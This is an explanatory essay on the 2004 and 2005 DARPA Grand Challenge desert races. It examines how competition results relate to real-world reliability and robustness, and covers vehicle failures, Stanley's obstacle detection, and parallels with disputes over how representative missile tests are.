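# What autonomous vehicle competitions did and did not reveal about real-world robustness

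## What a vehicle competition tests and what robustness means

In an autonomous vehicle competition, driverless vehicles attempt the same course or set of tasks under common rules, usually for a prize. The best-known series began in 2004, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard or steering it by radio. A second desert race followed in 2005 and an event on a closed town course in 2007. Since then, teams have raced driverless cars on tracks and entered driving software in simulated contests.

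Competition organisers record whether each vehicle finishes and rank the finishers by time. How well a finish predicts driving elsewhere is harder to determine and depends a good deal on what the organisers did for the vehicle beforehand.

### From a laser pulse to the steering wheel

Driving software has four main jobs: perception (sensing the surroundings), localisation (estimating the vehicle's position), planning (choosing a path) and control (moving the vehicle along that path). Suppose a hay bale lies on a desert track, 150 metres ahead of a robot travelling at 20 miles per hour (about 9 metres a second).

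Perception often begins with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Because the pulse travels out and back, the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a return after one microsecond means an object is 150 metres away. The scanner's angle at that instant gives the direction. Each return gives only one point, so the scanner sweeps its beam to build up a cloud of them. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes a sensor from the 2005 race that spun 64 lasers ten times a second and, in trials, picked out person-sized objects from up to 500 feet (about 150 metres) away. At 20 miles per hour, the robot moves about 90 centimetres between sweeps.

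So far the software has positions relative to the sensor. To put the bale on a map, it also needs the sensor's position and angle on the vehicle, the vehicle's tilt, and the vehicle's location on Earth. Every entrant in 2005 carried satellite positioning, which was generally accurate to within three feet but liable to fail under overpasses and in canyons, and most added inertial sensors that track the vehicle's own motion. Small errors of angle can put objects well out of place on the map. If the lidar points one degree away from its expected direction, a bale 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side. If the nose of the vehicle dips one degree further than the software has estimated, flat ground 30 metres ahead appears half a metre too high, and the map may show a phantom obstacle, which is an object that does not exist. Missing a real obstacle is worse. A Jeep with 11 laser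 scanners ran over hay bales and caught fire in the 2005 qualifying round after its sensors had gone out of alignment.

Planning then marks the area of the map under the bale as impassable, compares paths to the left and right of it, and chooses a path and a speed. Control converts these into a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting, measures where the vehicle actually went, and corrects any error. The cycle repeats many times a second. Because each stage uses the previous stage's output, a faultless planner can still steer into the bale if localisation is inaccurate. In *Systems for Safety and Autonomous Behavior in Cars* (2007), Özgüner, Stiller and Redmill, who had entered a vehicle in the 2005 race, wanted every stage to pass on a measure of its uncertainty along with its result, so that the last stage could judge how safe a manoeuvre was. They called this an ambitious goal.

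A vehicle also needs a fallback, which is what it does to reach a safe state after a fault or in a situation it cannot handle. The fallback is usually to stop, which delays the vehicle by a few minutes on an empty desert track but creates a new hazard in the middle lane of a motorway.

### The parts of a competition

A vehicle's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, traffic and other conditions in which its engineers intend it to drive. In a race, the organisers choose most of these conditions. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the agency picked the Mojave because its terrain best matched the places where US forces operated in the Middle East. It capped the field at 20 so that every vehicle could safely start and finish the 142-mile route in daylight on a single day, and it rejected a longer event because of the cost. These were sensible choices,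 but they meant that the final included no night driving and that each robot would get one attempt, in that day's weather.

Organisers then give the teams a route file, the digital description of the course. In 2005 DARPA handed it over two hours before the start. It held 2,935 waypoints, one every 237 feet on average, with speed limits and corridor widths, which is far more detail than a satellite navigator gives a driver. The file set the approximate route and maximum speeds, leaving the robot to find the track inside the corridor and avoid obstacles on it. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had 13 people edit the route in those two hours, using satellite images and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving. They marked washouts and underpasses as places to go slowly. An intervention is any human action that changes what an autonomous vehicle would otherwise have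 done. The rules prevented teams from intervening during the race by barring any contact with the vehicle, but the editors had already made some of the good driving decisions seen in the desert.

Before the final, teams take part in a qualification event, a set of shorter tests that decides which of them may enter. In 2004 this was an inspection followed by a course of about 1.4 miles at a California speedway, with obstacles that DARPA had designed to resemble those on the desert route. This was a reasonable way to screen teams, and it also gave them a chance to find out what kind of object their sensors missed. Scores were based on time, with deductions for hitting obstacles, speeding or leaving the course, so a faster time could make up for a collision, which is not the case on public roads. The final had a cruder rule, under which the fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours (an average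 of a little over 14 miles per hour) would take the whole prize and the others would earn nothing, however far they got.

Finally, organisers can pause a vehicle or shut it down through a radio link called the emergency stop. A staffed chase vehicle follows each robot, and its crew can also trigger the stop. Both safeguards are necessary to hold such an event responsibly. But when the crew halts a robot that is closing on another vehicle, nobody learns whether the robot would have stopped by itself.

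### Finishing once, finishing often, finishing in the rain

A capability is something a system can do at least once under given conditions, such as completing a course. Reliability is how often the system succeeds when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. A car that completes the course nine times in ten on the same kind of day has a reliability of 90 percent. Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those the system was built and tuned for. If engineers built and tuned the car in dry weather and it still finishes in the rain, that is some evidence of robustness.

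A race is good at revealing what driverless cars can do but poor at measuring how reliably they can do it. If 20 cars each have a 10 percent chance of finishing a desert course, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A car that finished would still have a 90 percent chance of failing if its team ran it again.

Repeated runs narrow the uncertainty about a car's reliability, but slowly. If a car finishes nine of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55 percent to above 99 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even a true rate of 90 percent on the 132-mile course of 2005 would mean about one failure every 1,250 miles, assuming faults occur at a constant rate per mile. Showing that a car is safe on public roads takes far more than 1,250 miles of driving.

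A car can also be robust without being reliable, or the reverse. If it finishes six runs in ten in both dry and wet weather, it is robust to rain but unreliable in both conditions. A car that finishes every dry run but no wet ones is reliable in the dry and not robust to rain. Robustness is specific to the kind of change, such as rain, dusk, a cyclist or a road that has been rerouted since it was surveyed, and coping with one is weak evidence that a car will cope with another. A race on one course in one day keeps most of these conditions fixed.

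### The step from test to use

Sociologists have studied this problem for technology in general, and Trevor Pinch's 1993 essay on testing is one of the starting points. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) summarises the idea by saying that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) cites Pinch for the view that nobody can fully know how representative a test is. A safety test has to resemble the world while leaving out the part that would hurt people, which is why test pilots fly without passengers. The tester must therefore decide which of endlessly many differences matter.

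Downer's example is the Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had misunderstood how aluminium fatigues under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salt air. They had never experimented with it, and the safety tests for the regulator missed the mistake because they did not cover that combination either. A racing team that builds its robot around the published rules runs a similar risk, because the competition may not test the conditions the team overlooked.

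Test results therefore support a claim about use only if the system did well in the test and the test was similar enough to the use. Instruments can establish how well the system did, but people have to judge whether the test was similar enough. Donald MacKenzie's 1989 study of missile accuracy shows what this judgement involves. The United States tested intercontinental missiles by firing them from California at the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In a war, Minuteman missiles would have flown north towards the Soviet Union from silos in places such as Montana and North Dakota. MacKenzie accepted that people treat most test results as fact. According to Marres and Stark, he argued that logic and reality are not enough to explain this, because practitioners also have to agree on what counts as adequate testing, and a test is "always open to challenge" by someone who disagrees.

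The MX, a missile with ten warheads, faced such a challenge in 1987, when a committee of the House of Representatives called it inaccurate and unreliable. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force Defends MX as Best Missile System in World*, the general in charge replied that the missile was more accurate than its design specification required, though he admitted concern that the latest shots had been less accurate than earlier ones. The five most recent shots had all used production missiles. Someone who thinks these shots best represent the missiles in the silos will give them more weight than the average of all launches, and may judge the MX differently from much the same record.

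Missile defence tests have been disputed for longer, and their differences from a real attack have been discussed more openly. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, notes that in a typical American flight test the defenders knew the nature of the target, its decoys, and the time and direction of the attack. Most tests used no decoys, or decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead. When an interceptor hit its target in May 2017, the head of the Missile Defense Agency called the test "exactly the scenario" to expect in a real engagement. Nobody denied the hit, but the Union of Concerned Scientists said the agency had simplified the test to improve the odds.

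In The Daily Signal, a former director of the agency defended the programme by arguing that crews in a real attack would also have some idea of the timing, since the physics of ballistic flight limits the possibilities and the location of a hostile country is known. That is a fair answer about timing, but it doesn't address the decoys. The two sides also disagree about what to count. The agency preferred a success rate for the final phase of interception, while the Arms Control Association's *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency’s 'Endgame Success' Argument* included failures earlier in the flight and counted 11 successes in 27. Deciding what to count is also a problem in driving when a robot with excellent path planning locks its brakes at the start line.

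More realistic tests would narrow the dispute, but they cost money and can fail in public. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, put a full flight test at around $100 million and noted that range safety limited where one could take place. In the 2008 article he argued that the tests were meant both to inform engineers and to convince Congress, and that after a run of failures the need to convince Congress pushed the programme towards easier tests. Özgüner and colleagues likewise list two purposes for big vehicle demonstrations and races, speeding up research and winning public support. An organiser with both in mind has some reason to set a course that somebody can finish.

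The analogy has a limit. No nuclear attack has put a missile defence to the test, but driverless cars now work on public roads every day, so researchers can check which judgements of similarity held up. Even so, real use does not always settle an argument. MacKenzie (1996) points out in *Knowing Machines* that supporters and critics of the Patriot missile drew opposite conclusions from the same events in the 1991 Gulf War.

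For vehicles, this judgement belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Different tests provide different evidence for it. In an open-loop test, engineers compare a system's output with recorded driving, so a bad steering command has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions do affect what happens next. A desert race is fully closed-loop, and in that respect it resembles real driving far more than a replay does, though it has little or no traffic.

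### Driverless driving before 2004

Long drives on public roads came before the competitions. In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose software did about 98 percent of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brake. That left around 50 of the roughly 2,850 miles for them to steer. The same year a German group under Ernst Dickmanns took a Mercedes from Bavaria to Denmark with a computer controlling both steering and speed and a person ready to take over. Demo '97 ran automated cars, buses and trucks together on Interstate 15 in San Diego. Some followed magnets in the roadway or a radar-reflective stripe along the lane, and others used cameras to track ordinary lane markings. According to Özgüner and colleagues, whose university took part, the organisers kept the scenarios on schedule with a timed script or with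 triggers tied to a location or a situation. These were real achievements, but the long drives relied on a person to take over when needed, and much of the road and traffic at Demo '97 had been arranged in advance.

Off-road research for the military, by contrast, had no lanes or magnets to rely on and no prepared terrain. By 2002 more than a decade of funding had yielded, in Scientific American's words, "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes". DARPA explained that a small number of research groups were working on very hard problems with methods that needed so much computation that their vehicles crawled, and that the field was counting on faster computers to raise the speed later. The agency wanted an average of at least 15 to 20 miles per hour over a useful distance. It also drew up a scale of difficulty for autonomous driving, from an unimproved road with dense waypoints up to unrestricted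 travel in which the vehicle plans its own route. A course with a waypoint every 237 feet belongs near the easy end of that scale. DARPA was asking for much more speed and distance than the prototypes had managed, but on a route that it would describe in detail.

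## 2004: no vehicle finishes the desert race

DARPA was working towards a deadline set by the U.S. Congress, which made it a goal in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001 that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Remotely controlled vehicles counted, and the fraction applied only to vehicles that the Army bought through a single programme, the Future Combat System. Even so, the Army would fall well short of the goal, as Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported.

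Prototypes were still slow, and DARPA decided that a prize would be the quickest and most cost-effective way to speed up development. It also hoped to attract people who would not normally work on a defence problem. Congress had already authorised prizes of up to $10 million, but the agency had never offered one. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, put the cost of the event at about $13 million, including the $1 million purse, and guessed that the teams' own research was worth four or five times as much, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra*.

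Teams had to find their own money. DARPA barred federal organisations from entering and barred teams and their sponsors from spending federal funds on the race, so a laboratory could not bring a robot it was building on a military contract. Budgets varied widely. Route Fifty put the parts and labour in the Red Team's Humvee, Sandstorm, at $3 million, while the leader of the Golem Group paid for much of his team's pickup with winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

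To win, a vehicle had to cover 142 miles in under ten hours. In its *Grand Challenge Rules*, issued in April 2003, DARPA promised that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle or avoid every obstruction on the route, so the difficulty was in the driving. The corridor could be as narrow as ten feet, and leaving it meant disqualification. DARPA also warned that satellite positioning alone would not be enough, and it excluded designs that relied on "brute force" to push obstacles aside.

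### From 106 applications to 13 starters

DARPA received 106 applications and 86 technical papers. It judged 45 of the proposed vehicles interesting enough to compete, but doubted that all of them would be ready in time. It chose 19 teams from the papers and six more after site visits. Twenty-one of those 25 teams came to the qualification event at the California Speedway, and 15 qualified.

Only eight teams completed the 1.4-mile qualifying course, so at least seven of the 15 finalists had not. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, the Red Team's technical report (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), reports that Sandstorm was the only robot to qualify under the original specification. DARPA seems to have relaxed the standard for the other finalists.

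DARPA's documents give different numbers for how many vehicles then raced. The agency's 2004 results list two teams, TerraHawk and the Blue Team, as having withdrawn before the start, which leaves 13. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) instead has 15 vehicles attempting the route, and DARPA (2014) repeated that figure in a tenth-anniversary article. The earlier count is better because it lists the teams by name and matches the count by a reporter at the scene for Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. The Blue Team's self-balancing motorcycle did appear at the start, but for a remote-control demonstration, in which it fell over.

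### Why thirteen runs ended

DARPA's official results give each failure a sentence or two. Sorted by cause, they look roughly like this:

| What ended the run | Vehicles, with miles covered |
|---|---|
| Left the route | Red Team (7.4), SciAutonics II (6.7), Team Caltech (1.3), SciAutonics I (0.75), Team ENSCO (0.2) |
| Missed an obstacle | Digital Auto Drive (6.0), Team CIMAR (0.45) |
| Phantom obstacle, loosely speaking | Team TerraMax (1.2) |
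| Throttle fault | Golem Group (5.2) |
| Failed in the start area | Virginia Tech, Axion Racing, Team CajunBot, Palos Verdes High School |

Some of these placements are debatable. TerraMax, a six-wheeled military truck, kept backing away from bushes beside the road. The bushes were real, so they count as phantom obstacles only because the truck reacted as if they blocked its way. A team member offered another explanation, telling Route Fifty that sensor data had overwhelmed the computer and that the software could not find its place on the map after a reboot. ENSCO's vehicle flipped on its first right-angle turn. That could equally count as a speed problem, and a team member admitted that the vehicle may have been built to go faster than necessary.

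Several failures came from settings that teams had chosen for good reasons. The Golem Group had limited the accelerator to half its travel, and its truck stalled on a steep hill. CajunBot's team had programmed the vehicle to understeer because the road was dirt, and it sideswiped a concrete barrier after about 20 yards. At the start line, Virginia Tech's brakes locked and Axion's vehicle circled the wrong way. Officials stopped the high school's car as it headed for the grandstand. They allowed a second try after some quick software changes, and the car hit a concrete barrier.

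### Sandstorm's 25 minutes

Urmson and colleagues published the most detailed account of any run. Sandstorm's main laser scanner scanned the ground one line at a time. Software scored the points on that line for slope and roughness, found the safe stretch closest to the planned path, and nudged the path towards the middle of that stretch. The team had designed this method for trails with raised or rough edges.

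Almost nine minutes in, the Humvee approached a gate about 3.6 metres wide, slightly too far to the left. The scanner detected the posts, but the software placed its correction beyond the post it needed to avoid and damped the steering change so heavily that the vehicle hardly turned. It hit that post, then hit another gate 19 seconds later. After a brief halt, it hit a reinforced post and pushed it for almost two minutes before knocking it down. The team already knew about this weakness. Two nights before the race, its technical director, Chris Urmson, had called Sandstorm "a battering ram of a car", according to Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert*. Officials let the vehicle continue, although each of the three collisions would be a crash on a public road.

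The next serious impact, with a boulder at about 23 minutes, resulted from the route planning that was meant to be the Red Team's great advantage. Fourteen people had helped edit the route before the start, but here the planned line lay about a metre to the left of the road's centre, and the software could adjust it only within a corridor that narrowed to one metre. Sandstorm, the team's Humvee, had detected the real road and was following it along the right-hand edge of the corridor. As the corridor narrowed, Sandstorm steered left to stay inside it, leaving the road and hitting the boulder. Urmson and colleagues concluded that it would have driven past if the limits had been looser.

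Two minutes later Sandstorm entered a hairpin on Daggett Ridge. The planned path had a sharp corner where it should have had a smooth curve, which triggered a filter that discarded the laser data as unreliable. According to the logs, the data were still reasonable. Without them, the software followed satellite positions blindly. Position error, the angular path and the steering method's tendency to cut corners contributed about equally to putting the vehicle 1.5 to 2 metres left of the road's centre. Its left wheels dropped over the edge and spun until the tyres melted, and the chase crew shut the vehicle down.

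Race-day accounts were rather different. A Red Team adviser told Route Fifty that Sandstorm had knocked off its front fender and lost its sensors. Popular Science reported the team's view that the sensors had never regained full function after a rollover ten days earlier. Urmson and colleagues found that the replacement scanner ran at 15 lines a second instead of the specified 50, but they saw no sign that this had caused any of the incidents. Race-day remarks are the only published explanations for most of the other vehicles' failures, so these explanations deserve some caution.

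### What the qualifying course had tested

DARPA's rules had promised that the qualifying obstacles would be "significantly less demanding" than those in the desert. This was sensible, because the event was partly a safety check and nobody wanted vehicles wrecked a week before the race. But on race day, nine of the 13 starters traveled less than 1.4 miles. DARPA based the starting order on its estimate of each vehicle's chances, which only partly predicted the results. The three vehicles that went furthest were all among its top four choices, but those ranked fifth, sixth and seventh never left the start area. The Golem Group was next to last in the order and came fourth.

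Sandstorm's preparations show how a vehicle could pass a qualifying test with an ability it would not have in the race. The qualifying course included a moving obstacle, so the Red Team wrote a module that stopped the vehicle whenever the bumper lasers detected something close to its path. The module worked at the speedway, but it also mistook gentle slopes for obstacles, so the team removed it for the race. Sandstorm therefore left Barstow with no way to stop for an obstacle, and its success in qualifying was not evidence of how it would handle one in the desert.

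The qualifying course also gave teams several days to run, repair and adjust their vehicles. The Golem Group's truck got through it with a half-open throttle, so nobody had reason to question the setting until the truck reached a steeper hill.

### The pause at mile 6.0

Digital Auto Drive's pickup was the surprise of the day. A very small team led by the brothers David and Bruce Hall had developed it, and it sensed the terrain with two video cameras and no lidar. Officials paused it at mile 6.0 to let a recovery truck through. When they released it, the pickup could not get over a football-sized rock.

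Bruce Hall told Scientific American that the software failed to choose a side at a fork and steered for the middle, where the rock lodged under a front wheel. Popular Science (2004) added that the team had set a feedback loop badly, so the computer gave too little throttle to climb over the rock. Neither account mentions the pause, but SIGNAL's *Racing Toward Robotics* reported that the vehicle "could not regain the route" afterwards.

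John Nagle, a member of Team Overbot, which was not among the finalists, offered a different theory in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004). He suspected that the pickup judged distance by comparing successive images from a moving camera, which doesn't work when the vehicle is stationary. That would explain a failure to restart. But it was a competitor's guess, and it fits poorly with what the Halls built, because two cameras mounted side by side can measure depth without moving.

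The throttle explanation is more convincing, but the pause may also have played a role, since a moving truck might have rolled over a rock that it could not climb from rest. No published account settles whether the wheel was already against the rock when officials stopped the truck. Under the rules, officials could treat a vehicle as disabled if it did not move within ten minutes of a restart, and disqualify it if they had to clear it out of the way.

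The pickup might have gone further if the organisers had not interrupted it at a bad moment. Still, cars on ordinary roads have to stop and set off again all the time, often on awkward ground, so the weakness was real. Event equipment may also have caused Sandstorm's brief halt before the third post. Urmson and colleagues attributed the halt to a false signal from the government-issued emergency stop, which had produced such signals in testing.

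### The 135 miles nobody drove

Nagle's more lasting point was about what the race had failed to test. The day was not especially hot, cold or windy, and no vehicle ran for long, so he concluded that the event had produced no new information about what works in off-road desert driving. That goes too far, since the Red Team learned about filters and corridors from its logs, but he was right about endurance. Sandstorm ran for 25 minutes up to the hairpin, against a limit of ten hours, so engineers learned very little about whether its computers would survive an afternoon of heat and vibration.

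A team that fixed everything that went wrong in 2004 would still have had many faults it had not seen, because all 13 vehicles together covered only about 29 miles. As a rough model, suppose each vehicle had a fault that occurred at random, on average once every 100 miles. The chance of that fault appearing even once across the whole field would be 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25 percent. Over the full 142 miles, the chance of it occurring in any single vehicle would be 1 − e^(−1.42), or about 76 percent.

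The race left even the sensors on the leading vehicle, the Red Team's Sandstorm, largely untested. The team had fitted radar to see through dust, but could not get clean enough data to connect it to the navigation software. The stereo cameras would have been little use in the early miles because Sandstorm was driving east into the rising sun.

The course layout also affected how bad the results looked. The road became narrow and steep at about mile five, and some teams complained that DARPA should have run the race in the other direction. Popular Science called this debatable, since the Primm end had silt beds and a steep ridge about 12 miles from the finish. But with a ridge at mile 12 instead of mile five, the same vehicles might have travelled further without better software, so miles completed on one course are a poor measure of ability.

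### Success or debacle

DARPA told Congress that the event had been a success. Much of its evidence was publicity: more than 330 accredited media representatives, over 450 television news segments and 45 million hits on its websites. It also cited more than 200 e-mails from people interested in entering the next race. As evidence of technical progress, it listed 20 ideas that independent evaluators had picked out as noteworthy. The list included the balancing motorcycle and three ideas marked as conceptual.

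The press judged the race more harshly. The Register's *DARPA figures out how to run a $2m robot race* (2004) called it a "flop", and Popular Science put "debacle" in its headline. Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) also used "debacle". Popular Science complained mainly about expectations. The race manager had spent months predicting a winner, and DARPA had converted a 6,500-seat casino arena in Primm to receive the finishers. Tether said afterwards that it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course".

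DARPA is more persuasive than its critics on recruitment. Applications for the 2005 race rose to 195, including 160 from new teams, which is much stronger evidence than website hits. But neither applications nor website hits show whether the vehicles could drive. The 2004 results gave no reason to think any of them could cross the desert, and the faster vehicles of 2005 do not change what DARPA knew at the time. The agency doubled the prize to $2 million and, as The Register reported, proposed a much more thorough qualification process.

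## 2005: five vehicles finish and small faults decide the ranking

On 8 October 2005, nineteen months after Sandstorm came to rest on Daggett Ridge, 23 driverless vehicles set out on a desert course of 132 miles that started and finished at Primm, Nevada. Five completed it. Stanley, Stanford University's modified Volkswagen Touareg, won the $2 million prize in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *five robots finish darpa racecourse* (2005) gives the times that DARPA announced for Carnegie Mellon's two Humvees: 7:04:50 for Sandstorm and 7:14:00 for H1ghlander. Gray Team, from Louisiana, came fourth. (DARPA's report to Congress makes Stanley 50 seconds faster, but it also puts the lead over Sandstorm at about 11 minutes, which fits the announced time better.)

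TerraMax, the truck that had backed away from bushes in 2004, came fifth. DARPA stopped it at sunset, about 80 miles in, because the chase crew could not safely follow it in the dark. It stood overnight with its engine running, received five gallons of diesel, and finished the next day at an average of 10.2 miles per hour. At that speed, the 132-mile course takes almost 13 hours, and DARPA credits only four vehicles with finishing within the ten-hour limit.

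DARPA had screened the field much more carefully than in 2004. Of the 195 teams that applied, 136 sent a video of their vehicle. Staff visited 118 of them and watched each vehicle make three runs over a course of about 200 metres. Forty-three semi-finalists went on to the qualification event at the California Speedway, and 23 of those reached the start. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

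### What DARPA supplied and left out

Two hours before the start, teams received a route file that defined a corridor 3 to 30 metres wide and speed limits from 5 to 50 miles per hour (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006).

DARPA set speed limits partly to protect the chase crews and the desert, and estimated that a vehicle driving at those speeds would need about six hours. For 68.2 percent of the course, Stanley drove at a speed that its software had calculated before the start from DARPA's limits and a cap on cornering forces. On the rest, it slowed down in response to its sensors. The limits brought the finishing times closer together, because no vehicle could gain much on the others where the limit was low.

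DARPA kept the route unfamiliar by closing the surrounding area to teams from 29 July and telling them only roughly where the course would run. The course had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, more than 50 utility poles along the road edge, and tunnels. Near the end, it went down Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side. The race tested vehicles on a new road but not in a new kind of terrain, because teams had practised in similar desert, some of them on the 2004 course.

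The course had no moving obstacles. The vehicles left at five-minute intervals, and when one caught up with another, officials paused the slower vehicle so that the faster one could steer around it. Stanley encountered only one other robot, H1ghlander, which was stationary at mile 101.5. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic, and that even in an empty desert its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

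### How Stanley told road from obstacle

Stanley carried five laser scanners on its roof, each tilted at a slightly different angle, so that their beams swept over the ground ahead as the car moved. Software divided that ground into a grid. In the simplest version, the software marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres, as drivable if the cell had points but no such difference, and as unknown if it had no points.

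In this version, errors of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt were enough to create phantom obstacles, some large enough to force the car off the road. The software marked 12.6 percent of the drivable ground in the team's labelled data as blocked.

The team noticed that the errors depended on time. Two points that the lasers measure at the same instant share the same tilt error, so the height difference between them is nearly right. If the measurements are further apart, the tilt estimate has drifted in between, and flat ground can appear to have a step in it. The team therefore treated every height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between the two measurements. The software marked an obstacle only if

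p(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height that counts as an obstacle and α is a probability threshold. A step of 20 centimetres is then strong evidence of an obstacle if the lasers measured both points almost together, and much weaker evidence if they did not.

A person drove the car over clear ground to provide data for choosing δ, α and the drift terms. The software labelled the strip beneath the car as drivable and a strip on either side as an obstacle. It then changed one parameter at a time and kept each change that improved the match with the labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent.

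A detector can also achieve a figure like that by missing real obstacles. To check for this, the team measured the share of roadside ground marked as obstacle, which fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent. That is reassuring but indirect evidence, because most of the roadside was flat and harmless and the labels did not separate the actual rocks from the rest.

The lasers found obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour. From the 2004 course, the team estimated that it would need to reach 35. For the extra range it used a colour camera that could look 70 metres ahead, and it let the lasers teach the camera what road looked like:

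1. The software took a patch of ground, typically 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the lasers had found clear.
2. It located the same patch in the camera image and recorded the colours of its pixels as a handful of averages, each with a spread (a mixture of Gaussians).
3. It marked pixels further away as drivable if their colours were close to one of those averages and they connected to the patch.
4. With each new image it updated the averages, added new ones for unfamiliar colours and discarded those with the least support.

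When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass in the qualification event, its camera software adjusted in less than a second. The software was robust in the strict sense, at least to changes in how the ground looked, because nobody had to anticipate every surface and angle of the sun.

Colour is a poor guide to whether a car can drive on something, though. Before Stanley reached the grass, the software had classed it as undrivable. In tests on flat roads, the method recognised about 90 percent of drivable ground at 10 to 20 metres but only 69 percent beyond 50 metres, and 55 percent at that distance in the mountains. So the team let the camera influence Stanley's speed but never its steering. If the camera showed no clear path within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour, which was slow enough to rely on the lasers. Most camera errors therefore only slowed the car. The team calculated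 that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

Other parts of the software suited the desert and little else. Rocks, brush and fence posts mostly lie along the edges of desert roads, so Stanley steered towards the middle and avoided many obstacles without detecting them. On a two-way road with traffic, steering towards the middle would cause head-on collisions. The team also raced without its radar, which had been good at detecting large objects such as abandoned vehicles. The radar's connection to the computer kept failing at the speedway, and the team reasonably judged that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast stretches of this race.

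### 418 clean miles and 17 stalls

While preparing for the race, Stanford's team kept a running estimate of the vehicle's reliability, which neither qualifying nor the race provided. The team measured the average distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The vehicle had no such failure in the last 418 miles before the qualification event, including a single 200-mile run round a test loop.

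Driving 418 miles without a failure is a good record for a research vehicle, but a car with that record could still have a high chance of failing during a 132-mile race. A car that fails at random, on average once every 140 miles, has a 5 percent chance of driving 418 miles without a failure (e^(−418/140)), so the record does not quite rule out such a car. Its chance of finishing the race would be only about 39 percent.

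A new fault appeared on race day. The stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, nearly always between miles 22 and 35. The software then attached the wrong times to the measurements, put them in the wrong places on the map and created phantom obstacles. Stanley swerved sharply for four of them. One swerve took it up onto the bank beside the road, and another happened on an open lake bed where there was nothing to avoid.

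Thrun and colleagues noted that the car was never in danger, since the bank at mile 22 was drivable. But a similar swerve in Beer Bottle Pass could have ended the winner's race. Stanley kept on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre line there, and the team suspected that driving that much further left would have been fatal in many places. After mile 37.85, the stalls recurred only once, at mile 120.66, with no visible effect.

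### Planning by hand and planning by laptop

Carnegie Mellon relied much more than Stanford on editing the route before the start, and produced a separate route for each Humvee (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005, *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*). Stanford's equivalent was a program that took about 20 seconds on a laptop to smooth the corners of DARPA's route and calculate speeds for them.

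In 2004 a misplaced line in the edited route steered Sandstorm into a boulder. In 2005 both Humvees finished, and the faster one was less than 3 percent slower than Stanley, so the race does little to settle which approach was better. The approaches differ more in what they would need on other routes. Stanford's method needed only DARPA's route file, while planning by hand takes skilled people, good imagery and a survey of the kind of road ahead every time the route changes, and it helps only as long as the road still matches the imagery.

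Stanley needed the coordinate file, but Thrun and colleagues concluded that a robot that simply followed the coordinates would probably not have got through Beer Bottle Pass. The corridor lined up poorly with the real road there, and Stanley's satellite positioning reported an error of 60 centimetres or more during 4.7 percent of the race.

### The filter in H1ghlander's engine

H1ghlander was the favourite and started first. Its team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, told Carnegie Mellon Today that the plan had been to finish half an hour ahead of the field. About two hours into the race, H1ghlander's engine began to lose power.

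*Carnegie Mellon Solves 12-Year-Old DARPA Grand Challenge Mystery* (Ackerman) quotes the team's logs from the days after the race. Whenever H1ghlander was requested to go faster than 20 miles per hour, it failed to reach the requested speed, even on long, level straights. On climbs it had apparently stopped, rolled backwards and tried again several times. The team estimated the lost time at more than 40 minutes. When a person drove the vehicle away from the finish line, the engine ran roughly and nearly died within 50 yards.

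The team tested the fuel, the oil and the transmission fluid, found nothing, and moved on to building a new vehicle for the next competition. Spencer Spiker, who had led the team's operations, found the cause by accident in 2017, when Carnegie Mellon brought its old robots out of storage for an anniversary. He leaned his knee against the running engine, and it started to die. He was pressing on a small filter between the engine's control module and its fuel injectors. A touch made the engine lose power, and a firm push stopped it. If nobody touched the filter, the engine ran normally from a cold start, which helps explain why the inspections after the race had missed the fault.

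Several team members suspected that the fault came from an accident on 19 September 2005, less than three weeks before the race. H1ghlander had just completed a 140-mile autonomous test and was driving itself back along a narrow track between a swamp and a slope of boulders. It raised so much dust that the chase car stopped to let it settle. Someone in the car saw trouble on the monitor and hit the emergency pause, but the Humvee had already climbed the slope to the right of the track and rolled over. It was running again by 22 September. The rollover may have damaged the filter, but nobody has shown that it did.

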